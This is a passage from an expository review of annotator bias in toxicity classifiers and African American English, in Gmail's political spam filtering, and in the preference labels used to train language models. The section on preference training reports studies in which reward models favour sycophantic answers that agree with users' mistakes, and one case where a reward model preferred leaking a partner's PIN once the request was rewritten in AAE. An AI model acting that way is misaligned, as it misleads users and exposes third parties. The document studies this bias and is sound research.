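Davidson and colleagues then compared only tweets containing the same word. The "-a" spelling of the n-word appeared in 2.25 per cent of AAE tweets and 0.15 per cent of white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing it, the 2017 classifier called 57.8 per cent of the AAE tweets hate speech and 64.5 per cent of the white-aligned ones, so the gap reversed. But it called AAE tweets offensive more often (41.8 per cent against 34.7). They conclude that the disparities mostly persist, though they are usually smaller.

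For the 2017 and 2018 datasets, that conclusion is too strong. With the harmful categories combined, both classifiers flagged over 99 per cent of tweets containing the n-word in both groups, and over 99 per cent of those containing "bitch". The groups differed only in which harmful label their tweets received. In two other datasets a gap remained, and the classifiers labelled AAE tweets containing the n-word as sexist about 1.5 times as often as the other group's.

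But these two words account for no more than about a quarter of the original disparity. The 2017 classifier flagged 22.2 per cent of AAE tweets and 8.4 per cent of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 percentage points, while at most 4 per cent of AAE tweets contained either word. The rest of the gap must come from other words, grammar or a real difference in how often the tweets were abusive, a possibility Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

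Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five datasets. The classifier trained on their labels still flagged AAE tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned tweets (2.3 and 1.2 per cent). The activists may have reacted to the dialect as crowd workers did, or the choice of tweets for the dataset may have produced the gap. Comparing this dataset with the crowd-labelled ones can't show which explanation is right, because both the tweets and the annotators differed.

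A recent experiment does separate them, although on a different task. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters that screen requests to image generators. They used a language model to rewrite 4,616 standard English requests in five other dialects, including AAE, and gave each rewrite the original's label, so annotators' reactions to dialect could not affect the labels. A filter trained only on the standard English requests still had false positive rates for the dialects that differed from its standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points, though the gap varied a lot between training runs. The gap fell to about 0.1 points when dialect requests made up 1 per cent of the training data.

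The choice of training text alone can produce a dialect gap. The Twitter datasets have a different fault, since they contain plenty of AAE but very little that annotators considered harmless. Machine-written dialect may be easier for a filter to learn than dialect written by people.

### Swearwords and grammar

If classifiers react mainly to swearwords, removing them should lower the scores. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, using BERT classifiers trained on the 2017 and 2018 datasets. From 50,000 tweets that were very likely AAE, they took about 6,000 that contained swearwords and used a program to replace those words with milder ones of similar meaning.

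| Classifier's label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| 2017 dataset: hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 dataset: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| 2018 dataset: hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% |

When the researchers checked 50 of the reworded tweets by hand, only 78 per cent had both lost all their swearwords and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the test and broadly confirmed the result, but found that the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

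Harris and colleagues also looked for four kinds of AAE grammar, such as the habitual "be" and "ain't". The 2017 classifier labelled 28.5 per cent of all 50,000 tweets as offensive, and between 27.9 and 28.7 per cent of the tweets containing each of the three most common kinds. (The fourth kind appeared in only 138 tweets.) Grammar seems to matter little here, but the comparison tweets were also AAE, so this test would not detect a classifier that penalised the whole dialect equally.

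Evidence from other tools suggests that swearing does not fully explain the bias. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) compared six tools on tweets, YouTube comments and transcribed interviews. Most still showed a bias linked to AAE expressions after statistical controls for grammar, types of word and meaning.

The annotators may still have been right to call the tweets offensive. Harris and colleagues summarise the 2017 dataset's "offensive" category as covering any text with profanity, whether or not it did harm. An annotator who labelled friendly swearing offensive applied that definition correctly, and the fault lies in the category. However, Davidson and colleagues report that the dataset's creators told annotators to judge the whole tweet in context and not to decide by particular words.

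### Telling annotators about the dialect

The last part of the 2019 study isolated the annotators' effect by keeping the tweets the same and changing what the annotators knew. Sap and colleagues chose 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, balanced by dialect and label, and collected five annotations per tweet in each of three conditions, with different Mechanical Turk workers for each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The workers rated whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives average ratings of the AAE tweets, with "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

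| What annotators saw | Annotators | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 110 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| The tweet and its dialect | 143 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| The tweet and the author's likely race | 81 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

All the reductions are statistically significant except the one from 0.33 to 0.30. The paper describes a plain *t* test, which can overstate the evidence when each person rates 50 to 80 tweets, as in POPQUORN. But if annotators' personal rating levels varied as much as in POPQUORN, and each annotator rated the same number of tweets, the fall from 0.55 to 0.44 would still be more than three times its standard error.

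How the tweets were collected can't explain this fall, because all three groups judged the same tweets. Annotators' labels for AAE therefore depend partly on what they know about its speakers. *Annotators with Attitudes* also compared people on identical posts, and in one of its two experiments, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive.

However, the extra information was not neutral. The instructions told annotators that certain terms, including the ending "-ass", are harmless in AAE. In the race condition, they also included worked examples, one of which classed a sentence containing "my black ass" as not toxic. The instructions warned that workers whose answers differed a lot from what the researchers wanted might get fewer tasks. Some of the fall is probably due to compliance, and some may come from a wish not to seem prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues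 raise. They report the effect only for AAE tweets, so the instructions might also have made annotators more lenient about all tweets.

About 75 per cent of the annotators were white, and no AAE speakers supplied a reference label for the tweets. The experiment thus shows that the ratings can change, but not which rating is right. It also does not show how much of the original 0.42 correlation came from the annotators and how much from the search terms.

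### What in-group annotators say about reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case for a reference label. Members of the targeted group now use these insults among themselves, out of pride or friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked in-group annotators to judge 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and six of them judged the n-word posts.

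The annotators judged whether each slur was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the group. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post, both if the author was a member and if not. The researchers compared the share of annotators who wanted each post reported with Perspective's identity-attack score. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

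| Slur | Agreement on whether it was reclaimed | Average gap from Perspective, author a member | Average gap from Perspective, author an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word match the annotators' judgments much better on the assumption that an outsider wrote every post. Almost all of these posts scored 0.40 or higher, including one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a similar problem from a 2021 study, in which a toxicity scorer rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

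The annotators hardly agreed with one another, though. They saw only the text, had no training, and sometimes lacked the background to interpret it. Two people read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one connected it with Beyoncé. In interviews, members of the same group disagreed about who may use a word. Six AI researchers don't represent Black Twitter users, but their disagreement makes it doubtful that in-group annotators would have given Sap and colleagues a single correct label for every tweet.

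### Newer moderation models and the end of Perspective

Many platforms now use language models for moderation, often with a written policy for the model to apply. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four models built for moderation and four general ones on the same 300 posts. The models agreed little with the annotators' majority label, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every kappa was negative, and the highest was 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model designed mainly to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every post that used a slur in a reclaimed sense.

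Chance and Chang conclude that models fail most on language reclaimed in Black communities, but disagreement among the annotators weakens that conclusion. When annotators agree no better than chance on whether the n-word is reclaimed, their majority label is weak evidence of how the post uses the word, and even an excellent model would score near zero. Models did best on the b-word, where annotators also agreed most. WildGuard's result doesn't depend on annotator agreement, because a model that flags everything can't be distinguishing between uses.

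Adding a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation helped one model, ShieldGemma, whose F1 at recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, its violation scores also fell for derogatory posts, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The study used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

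The effect of AAE on false positive rates varies by filter. In tests by Kim and colleagues, one open-source filter flagged 15.6 per cent of harmless requests in standard English and 32.4 per cent of the same requests in AAE. Random typing errors that changed the text about as much had almost no effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the difference. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged almost no harmless requests in either dialect, but it caught fewer toxic requests in AAE (26.9 per cent) than in standard English (30.0 per cent).

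Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, says in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the tool will close after 31 December 2026, and that users who need to move to another service will get no direct help. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that used or studied the tool, that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

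Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or exactly how they worked. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether Perspective over-flags AAE because of the annotators, their instructions or the text they saw. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that research on the tool can continue. Perspective's influence will also outlast it in other systems. Developers used it to filter language models' training data, which disproportionately removes AAE. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

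## Spam reports as labels and the dispute over Gmail's filter

Gmail users who press "report spam" act as unpaid annotators for Google's spam filter. In its reply to a complaint by three Republican Party committees, Google (2022) wrote that user feedback is "key to this filtering process". The committees had accused Gmail of helping Democrats by sending Republican campaign emails to the spam folder. The dispute has continued since, partly over whether users' reports biased the filter.

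### What a spam report records

Crowd workers labeling the 2018 Twitter dataset judged the tweets they were given and chose from four labels, one of which was "spam". Gmail users get no list or instructions, and they decide whether to label anything. Google counts any email the user doesn't want as spam, as Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, while researchers usually mean unsolicited mail.

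According to Google, people report emails because they didn't know they had subscribed, because the sender writes too often, or because they are clearing out a full inbox. The wording of the message need not matter. A report is often a judgment of the sender, and when a user moves one message to the spam folder, Gmail generally puts later mail from that sender there too.

Reports also affect a sender's standing with Gmail as a whole. In its *Email sender guidelines*, Google tells senders to keep their spam rate, roughly the share of delivered messages that recipients report, below 0.3 per cent. Reports from three annotators in a thousand are enough to reach that limit. Some of the other 997 wanted the email, some deleted it and some never noticed it, but none of them expressed a view.

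Let *u* be the share of recipients who don't want a sender's mail, and *h* the chance that one of them reports it instead of just deleting it. If nobody reports mail they want, the spam rate is

$$c = u h$$

Suppose 20 per cent of each party's recipients don't want its emails. If 1 per cent of those people report party A's mail and 2 per cent report party B's, the spam rates are 0.2 and 0.4 per cent, and only party B exceeds the limit. That would be annotator bias, because equally unwelcome mail gets different labels. But party B would also reach 0.4 per cent if 40 per cent of its recipients didn't want the mail, perhaps because the party had bought their addresses, and only 1 per cent of them reported it.

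With paid annotators, a researcher can separate differences between annotators from differences between items by giving everyone the same items. But campaigns write mostly to their own lists, so different people label the two parties' mail. The filter also affects which labels it receives. Once it sends a campaign's emails to the spam folder, it gets a correction only if a user opens that folder and moves a message back, and Iqbal and colleagues note that people very rarely open it.

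### The 2020 election study

Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University created 34 accounts on each of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed the accounts to emails from Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 messages between July and November 2020.

They left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In these accounts, Gmail sent 67.6 per cent of Republican emails to spam but 8.2 per cent of Democratic ones. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam. Outlook's rates were 95.8 per cent for Democratic emails and 75.4 per cent for Republican ones, and Yahoo's gap was 14.2 percentage points.

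If spam means unsolicited mail, none of these emails were spam, because the accounts had subscribed to them, and Gmail's false positive rates were 67.6 and 8.2 per cent. Under Google's own definition, the rates cannot be calculated, because the accounts did not belong to real people who might or might not want the mail.

The two parties write different emails, so the researchers also paired similar Republican and Democratic messages. They matched them on ten features, such as length, number of links and words in capitals, and separately on the vocabulary of six groups of topics. Gmail's gap shrank by about 17 points at most and stayed above 40. It shrank on subjects such as "radical left", which few Democrats had written about and where Gmail had sent almost all Republican emails to spam.

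Iqbal and colleagues conclude that the sender's party appears to play some role. The matching doesn't quite support this, because it covers only the emails' contents, and spam labels are largely about senders. The researchers chose not to match on the sending server, reasoning that more than 80 per cent of each party's mail came through four large marketing firms, which a filter was unlikely to penalise. However, only two of the four firms were the same for both parties. Google objected that the study had also left out domains and whether senders had authenticated their mail. A difference in the senders' reputations could therefore still explain the gap, though wording alone can't.

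The other 12 accounts on each service tested how users' actions affect the filter. Four read every email, four repeatedly moved everything in the inbox to spam, and four repeatedly moved everything in spam to the inbox. Reading made almost no difference. The table shows how much mail Gmail sent to spam after five rounds of the other two actions.

| What the Gmail user did | Republican emails | Democratic emails |
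|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Moved all inbox mail to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Moved all spam to the inbox | 5.3% | 0% |

Gmail evidently gives a lot of weight to the labels of the account's own user, although the test used only four accounts per action. The gap in the second row narrowed partly because the Republican rate had much less room to rise. When users moved messages out of spam, Outlook's spam rates fell by only 5 points for Democrats and 8.3 for Republicans.

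Nobody had reported anything in the untouched accounts, though, so if reports produced the gap there, they came from other Gmail users. Iqbal and colleagues themselves suggest that the filters may have learned from some voters' reports and applied what they learned to everyone else's mail.

The researchers also gave the recipient accounts names common in five ethnic groups and varied the stated age and gender. None of these recipient traits affected the filtering. The study did not vary the dialect, nationality or first language of the people writing the emails.

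Republican committees treated the study as proof that Google was suppressing their mail. The researchers wrote in the paper that they had "no reason to believe" that the services had deliberately tried to influence voters. One of them, Muhammad Shahzad, told The Washington Post that "Gmail isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed" and objected to people cherry-picking the findings. The Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) of the committees' complaint quotes this remark. It also lists limits that the researchers acknowledged in the published version, including that they didn't know how many other users had reported each email, which they would need to know to test the effect of user reports.

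### Reports, sending habits or intent

Google says its filters respond to what users want and treat every sender alike. A spokesman repeated this in 2025 in Campaigns & Elections' *GOP Campaign Committees Ask FTC to Investigate Gmail for Bias*, naming users' spam reports as one of the signals. But a filter that applies the same rule to every sender will still pass on annotator bias if users report one party's mail more readily. The FEC noted that Google's reply to the complaint did not explain the gap with any specificity. Figures on how often users reported each party's emails would have been the obvious evidence.

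A second explanation is that the senders are at fault. Experts who track spam worldwide, cited by the security news site Krebs on Security (2025), say that filters block more mail from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, because its sending methods are much more like those of spammers than are those of ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. In late July 2025, emails with WinRed links hit spam traps at about four times the rate of emails with ActBlue links, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*.

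A spam trap is an address that no real person uses, so mail generally reaches it only when a sender has guessed, bought or failed to clean up its addresses. Annotators' politics can't affect that figure. It suggests a higher *u* in the formula for Republican mail in 2025, but it isn't direct evidence about 2020. The Examiner piece accepts that the filtering may be legitimate but objects to how much unaccountable power a few companies have over political mail.

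The Republican National Committee (RNC) alleged that Google deliberately diverted RNC emails in Gmail for a short period each month from February to September 2022. This tended to happen at the end of the month, when the RNC raised the most money, and no other provider did it, according to Courthouse News' *RNC asks to reboot email discrimination case against Google* (2025).

The timing could be innocent if campaigns send more mail at the end of the month. In the 2020 study, Gmail sent a larger share of each party's emails to spam in weeks when that party sent more (*r* = 0.44 for Republicans and 0.45 for Democrats). Volume is a weaker explanation for the RNC's other allegations, which Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* quotes. The RNC claimed that the diversions stopped when it sued in October 2022, even though it was then sending more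 emails, and that its spam rate had been within Google's suggested limits. These claims never went to trial. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the evidence of partisan bias in the filter was never credible. That is a fair comment on motive, but Iqbal and colleagues did measure a real gap between the parties.

In a newer audit, the Republican project Inbox.GOP reviewed more than 12,000 emails and claimed to have confirmed a serious bias against Republican fundraising emails, according to the conservative outlet Townhall (2026). The test accounts opened and clicked on both parties' mail equally. This rules out the accounts' own behaviour as the cause, but other users' spam reports and the senders' reputations remain possible causes, as in 2020.

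### A blocklist and the missing donations

Before any software reads a message, the receiving server checks the sender's domain and IP address (the numerical address of the sending machine) against at least one blocklist, as Farley (2026) explains in *Email isn't decentralized, and that's fine*. Outside organisations maintain these lists, and several email services can use the same one.

One such list had a part in the costliest episode so far. In a study published on 7 July 2026, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, of the universities of Iowa and Alabama respectively, estimated how many donations Republicans lost to spam filtering in 2025. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, a New York Post article, reports two periods:

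- From February to April, first-time donations through WinRed fell 83 per cent below normal among Outlook users.
- From 30 June to 15 September, they fell 75 per cent below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The period starts when a Republican consulting firm first alerted Google and ends when Google stopped using a popular blocklist that, according to Barrabi, was wrongly flagging the emails.

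Ellis and Powell put the total loss at 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. For comparison, the three main Republican committees raised $377 million in 2025. The estimate depends on what they took as the normal level. It works out at about $823 per donation, which is a lot for a first gift in response to an email, so the total may include later gifts that the same donors would have made.

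A political decision at Google could not have reduced donations from people who use Outlook and Yahoo, so the pattern fits a shared cause better. A blocklist can penalise careful senders along with careless ones. Republican campaigns share WinRed's links, so one mark against its domain could affect all of them. Inbox.GOP posted an example in which Gmail warned that a WinRed link in a Republican committee's email pointed to a site that had hosted phishing pages.

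If the blocklist caused the losses, they are not evidence of annotator bias unless the list's maintainers relied on users' complaints. To prevent the losses, Google would have had to stop using the list, because retraining the filter on better labels would not have helped.

### The rulings and the verified sender programme

The Republican committees told the FEC in April 2022 that Gmail's filter was an illegal corporate contribution to Democrats. The commissioners voted 6–0 to dismiss the complaint in January 2023, according to the FEC's *MUR #7991* summary. Their analysis accepts, for the sake of argument, that the filter affected Republicans more than Democrats. The filtering would count as a contribution only if Google's purpose was to influence an election, and the commissioners found Google's commercial explanation for filtering spam credible.

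On 16 January 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the RNC's lawsuit in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). Most of the court's reasons rested on the fact that the RNC sends mail to Gmail users but doesn't use Gmail itself. It therefore could not invoke California's rules for companies that carry messages or the state's civil rights law. The judges refused an injunction because the RNC itself had alleged that the problem stopped in 2022. They also warned that giving email services a legal duty of care towards senders could deter useful spam filtering. The ruling does not set a precedent. It does not establish why the emails went to spam, because the case ended before either side had to prove anything.

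Republican campaigns got much of what they wanted from Google anyway. In August 2022 the FEC approved a pilot that would let mail from registered political committees initially avoid Gmail's usual filter. Google announced a similar arrangement, the Gmail Verified Sender Program, in August 2026 through what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a quiet update to its help pages. One Democratic strategist called it a "VIP lane for campaigns", and strategists in both parties expected it to matter a great deal.

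Since 8 September 2026, candidates, parties and other political committees in the United States have been able to join if they meet Google's identity and security requirements. They must also keep their spam rate below 0.3 per cent (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political*). Google measures that rate over 14 days (Gudeman, 2026, *The BIG Gmail Inbox Shift that Nonprofits Newsletter Writers need to Know*).

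Google still relies on the annotators' labels under the programme but uses them differently. More campaign mail should reach the inbox, where users can see and report it, so the filter will cause fewer missing labels. However, the spam rate still depends on both how many people don't want the mail and how readily they report it. If one party's recipients report equally unwelcome emails more often, its campaigns will reach the limit sooner.

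## How annotator bias reaches language models through preference labels

Preference labels train systems that write text, unlike toxicity labels and spam reports, which train systems that sort it. If annotators favour one dialect or one kind of user, the bias can therefore affect every answer a chatbot gives. Training can also make a mild preference much stronger.

### From 60 per cent of annotators to 98 per cent of answers

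A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, and after that on preference labels.

When fitting the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, most developers assume that the chance of an annotator preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is the logistic function of the gap between the scores:

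$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

If a share *p* of annotators prefer *a*, the best-fitting gap is the one that makes this formula equal *p*:

$$r(a)-r(b) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Finally, the developer trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the chance that the model writes answer *y* before this training and $\pi(y)$ the chance afterwards. Training tries to maximise

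$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This requires $r(y)-\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ to be the same for every answer, and comparing two answers then gives

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

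Suppose annotators compare two answers with the same content, one in mainstream English and one in African American English (AAE), and 60 per cent prefer the mainstream version. The fitted reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the mainstream version by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that wrote the two versions equally often before training would write the mainstream one 98 per cent of the time afterwards.

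| Annotators who prefer the mainstream version | Mainstream answers, weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model reproduces the annotators' split, and smaller weights exaggerate it. At a weight of 0.1, even a model that initially answered AAE speakers in AAE 90% of the time would end up answering them in mainstream English more than 85% of the time.

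These figures describe the optimum, which real training only approximates. Many developers also skip the reward model and train directly on preference labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same optimum. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested how much bias DPO passes on. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who leaned towards certain names. An annotator with the average lean would pick the favoured kind of name about 73 per cent of the time when two answers were otherwise equal. The language model used both kinds equally often before training and the favoured kind 96 per cent of the time afterwards. Labels from real annotators, who favoured longer answers, made the model's answers longer.

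In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied a different bias, towards answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they had a language model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others.

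They also prove that a majority preference does not always produce a higher average score, because the reward model fits log-odds rather than counting wins. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer the mainstream version in nine pairs of answers, but 90 per cent prefer the AAE version in the tenth pair. The nine mild preferences have log-odds of 0.20 each and add up to 1.8, while the strong one subtracts 2.2, so the AAE versions score higher on average. Under a heavy penalty, training would favour AAE.

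It is less clear why annotators would reward agreement with a mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some annotators share the mistake, and they expect the bias to be worst when people judge answers to their own questions, but they have not tested this. Working conditions might also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress, for instance from also reviewing disturbing material, could shift many annotators' choices in the same direction, but they present no data for this hypothesis.

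### Reward models and African American English

The 60 per cent in the example is invented, but researchers have tested real reward models on AAE. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 requests from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the requests and answers into AAE with a program that applied ten rules for grammar and ten for pronunciation spellings. They then checked how often each of 17 reward models still gave the better answer the higher score.

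All 17 reward models were less accurate on the African American English (AAE) versions, by about 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but after translation into AAE it preferred an answer that gave out a PIN.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that models gave to the same answers in AAE and in mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher, even when the request was in AAE, so a language model trained on these scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English.

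The result is much less clear for text that people wrote. In 2,365 pairs, people had rewritten AAE tweets and other real AAE texts in mainstream English. Six reward models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no requests attached and were unlike the answers that reward models normally score, which could have hidden a bias. But AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of the translation program's output at only about 3 out of 5, so reward models may have given the machine translations lower scores for awkward writing rather than for AAE.

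The loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence of a problem for AAE speakers than the lower scores are, but it doesn't show that annotators caused it. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the datasets used to train reward models, and they suggest this explains part of the loss. Kim and colleagues' image-request filters had a similar weakness when their training data contained no dialect.

Even a real preference for mainstream English would not always be annotator bias. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American English (AAE) rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. If AAE speakers' judgements are the benchmark, a reward model that favours mainstream answers could be consistent with them.

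### Opinions and demographic details

Reward models also match some people's opinions better than others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) put 493 questions from US opinion surveys to seven reward models, converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups.

How closely a reward model matched a group's views depended most on which model was used, but the models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt and asking for its view made little difference.

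Some groups may consistently rank higher than others partly because the reward models have weak preferences. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would still come closest to the groups whose members were most evenly divided. Elle therefore isn't quite right that no group would consistently rank higher than another if reward models had independent preferences. The seven models were also early open models, and Elle collected most of the data in 2024.

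On one test of stereotypes, the models differed more. Two preferred sentences that expressed a stereotype, while several others showed no preference even between a stereotype and an irrelevant sentence about a dog.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used pairs of requests that differed only in whether the person described was black or white, or female or male, in cases where this should not affect the answer. A language model wrote 16 answers to each request. The researchers kept the answers that contained no wording specific to either group and had a reward model score each one under both versions of the request.

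The same answer scored higher under the white version in 69.0 per cent of comparisons and under the male version in 73.8 per cent. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases. Most of this difference does not affect training, because the researchers' method compares only answers to the same request. If every answer to one request scores 0.24 points higher, their order stays the same.

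A smaller part does have an effect. When scored under the white version, answers that the language model had written for that version gained 0.33 points, but answers written for the black version gained only 0.15. Half of the difference, 0.09, is a bonus for an answer that fits the group it was written for. The bonus for gender is 0.15. The reward model thus encourages a language model to tailor its answers to race and gender even when neither is relevant.

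Demir and colleagues then trained a small language model with these scores. Its answers improved overall, but it treated the groups less equally than before. The gap between groups in hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, was larger than under any of the four corrected training methods they tried. They tested only one reward model, and its developers had used both people and AI to curate its training data, so the bias can't confidently be attributed to human annotators.

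### The same labels with different base models

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model, which already has tendencies. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much the reward model keeps these tendencies. They trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, using identical preference labels and settings. They then had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

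Reward models based on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those based on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". With about 77,000 preference labels, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before any training on preference labels.

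Training on more preference labels, about 100,000, made the difference between reward models based on Gemma and Llama much smaller, but those based on Qwen still differed from both. Two reward models from other developers still differed greatly after more than 630,000 labels, although their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

Reward models trained on the same labels still differed in their values, which is the main evidence against attributing all of a reward model's preferences to annotators. But this evidence comes from one-word answers about achievement and relationships. Christian and colleagues did not test dialect or race, where base models might differ less.

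### How much of the bias comes from annotators

None of these studies can isolate the share of the bias that comes from annotators. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which the base model accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how differently ten reward models ranked words. The other 73 per cent combines annotators' influence with chance and with differences in training methods and in the answers available for comparison. Neither figure includes bias that all ten models share, whether it came from pretraining or from annotators.

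The reverse experiment keeps the base model constant and changes the annotators. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to requests about gender. They trained models on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group they compared, and repeated this with seven models.

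| Ratings used for training | Result compared with the other group's ratings |
|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | 3.4 points better on toxicity |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | 5.0 points better on emotional awareness |
| White participants' instead of Black participants' | 4.7 points better on emotional awareness |

The choice of annotators can change a model's behaviour, though in this study technical choices such as the rating scale changed it more. The direction of the annotators' effect is not obvious from their ratings. Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet training on their ratings produced less emotionally aware models. One possible reason is that a model learns from the contrast between good and bad answers, and generous ratings may contain less contrast.

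Ali and colleagues drew all the items from one pool of 1,761, but each person rated only five of them, and each item got about three ratings. The groups' training sets must therefore have contained some different items, which could account for some of the differences.

The answers that annotators compare are a third possible source of bias, as the choice of tweets was for toxicity classifiers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined stylistic features such as jargon. In a sample of the data used to train four reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then made pairs of answers that differed mainly in jargon. On more than half of these pairs, the reward models' rankings differed from those of the majority of human judges, usually because the models scored the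 answer with jargon higher.

Part of this exaggeration arises as it did with toxicity classifiers, because even a tiny learned advantage decides every pair that is otherwise equal. But a reward model also scored answers higher for features of style that people slightly disliked. Across five such features, the average correlation with preference was 0.36 for the model and −0.12 for people. In ordinary data, an answer with jargon may also be more accurate or more complete, so a reward model can learn to reward jargon even when annotators chose the answer for other reasons. A reward model could likewise learn to penalize AAE if the best answers in a dataset were nearly all in mainstream English.

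The votes alone can't settle the matter. Ferrara and colleagues write the chance that annotator *k* prefers *a* to *b* as the logistic function of

$$q(a) - q(b) + \theta_k(\delta_a - \delta_b)$$

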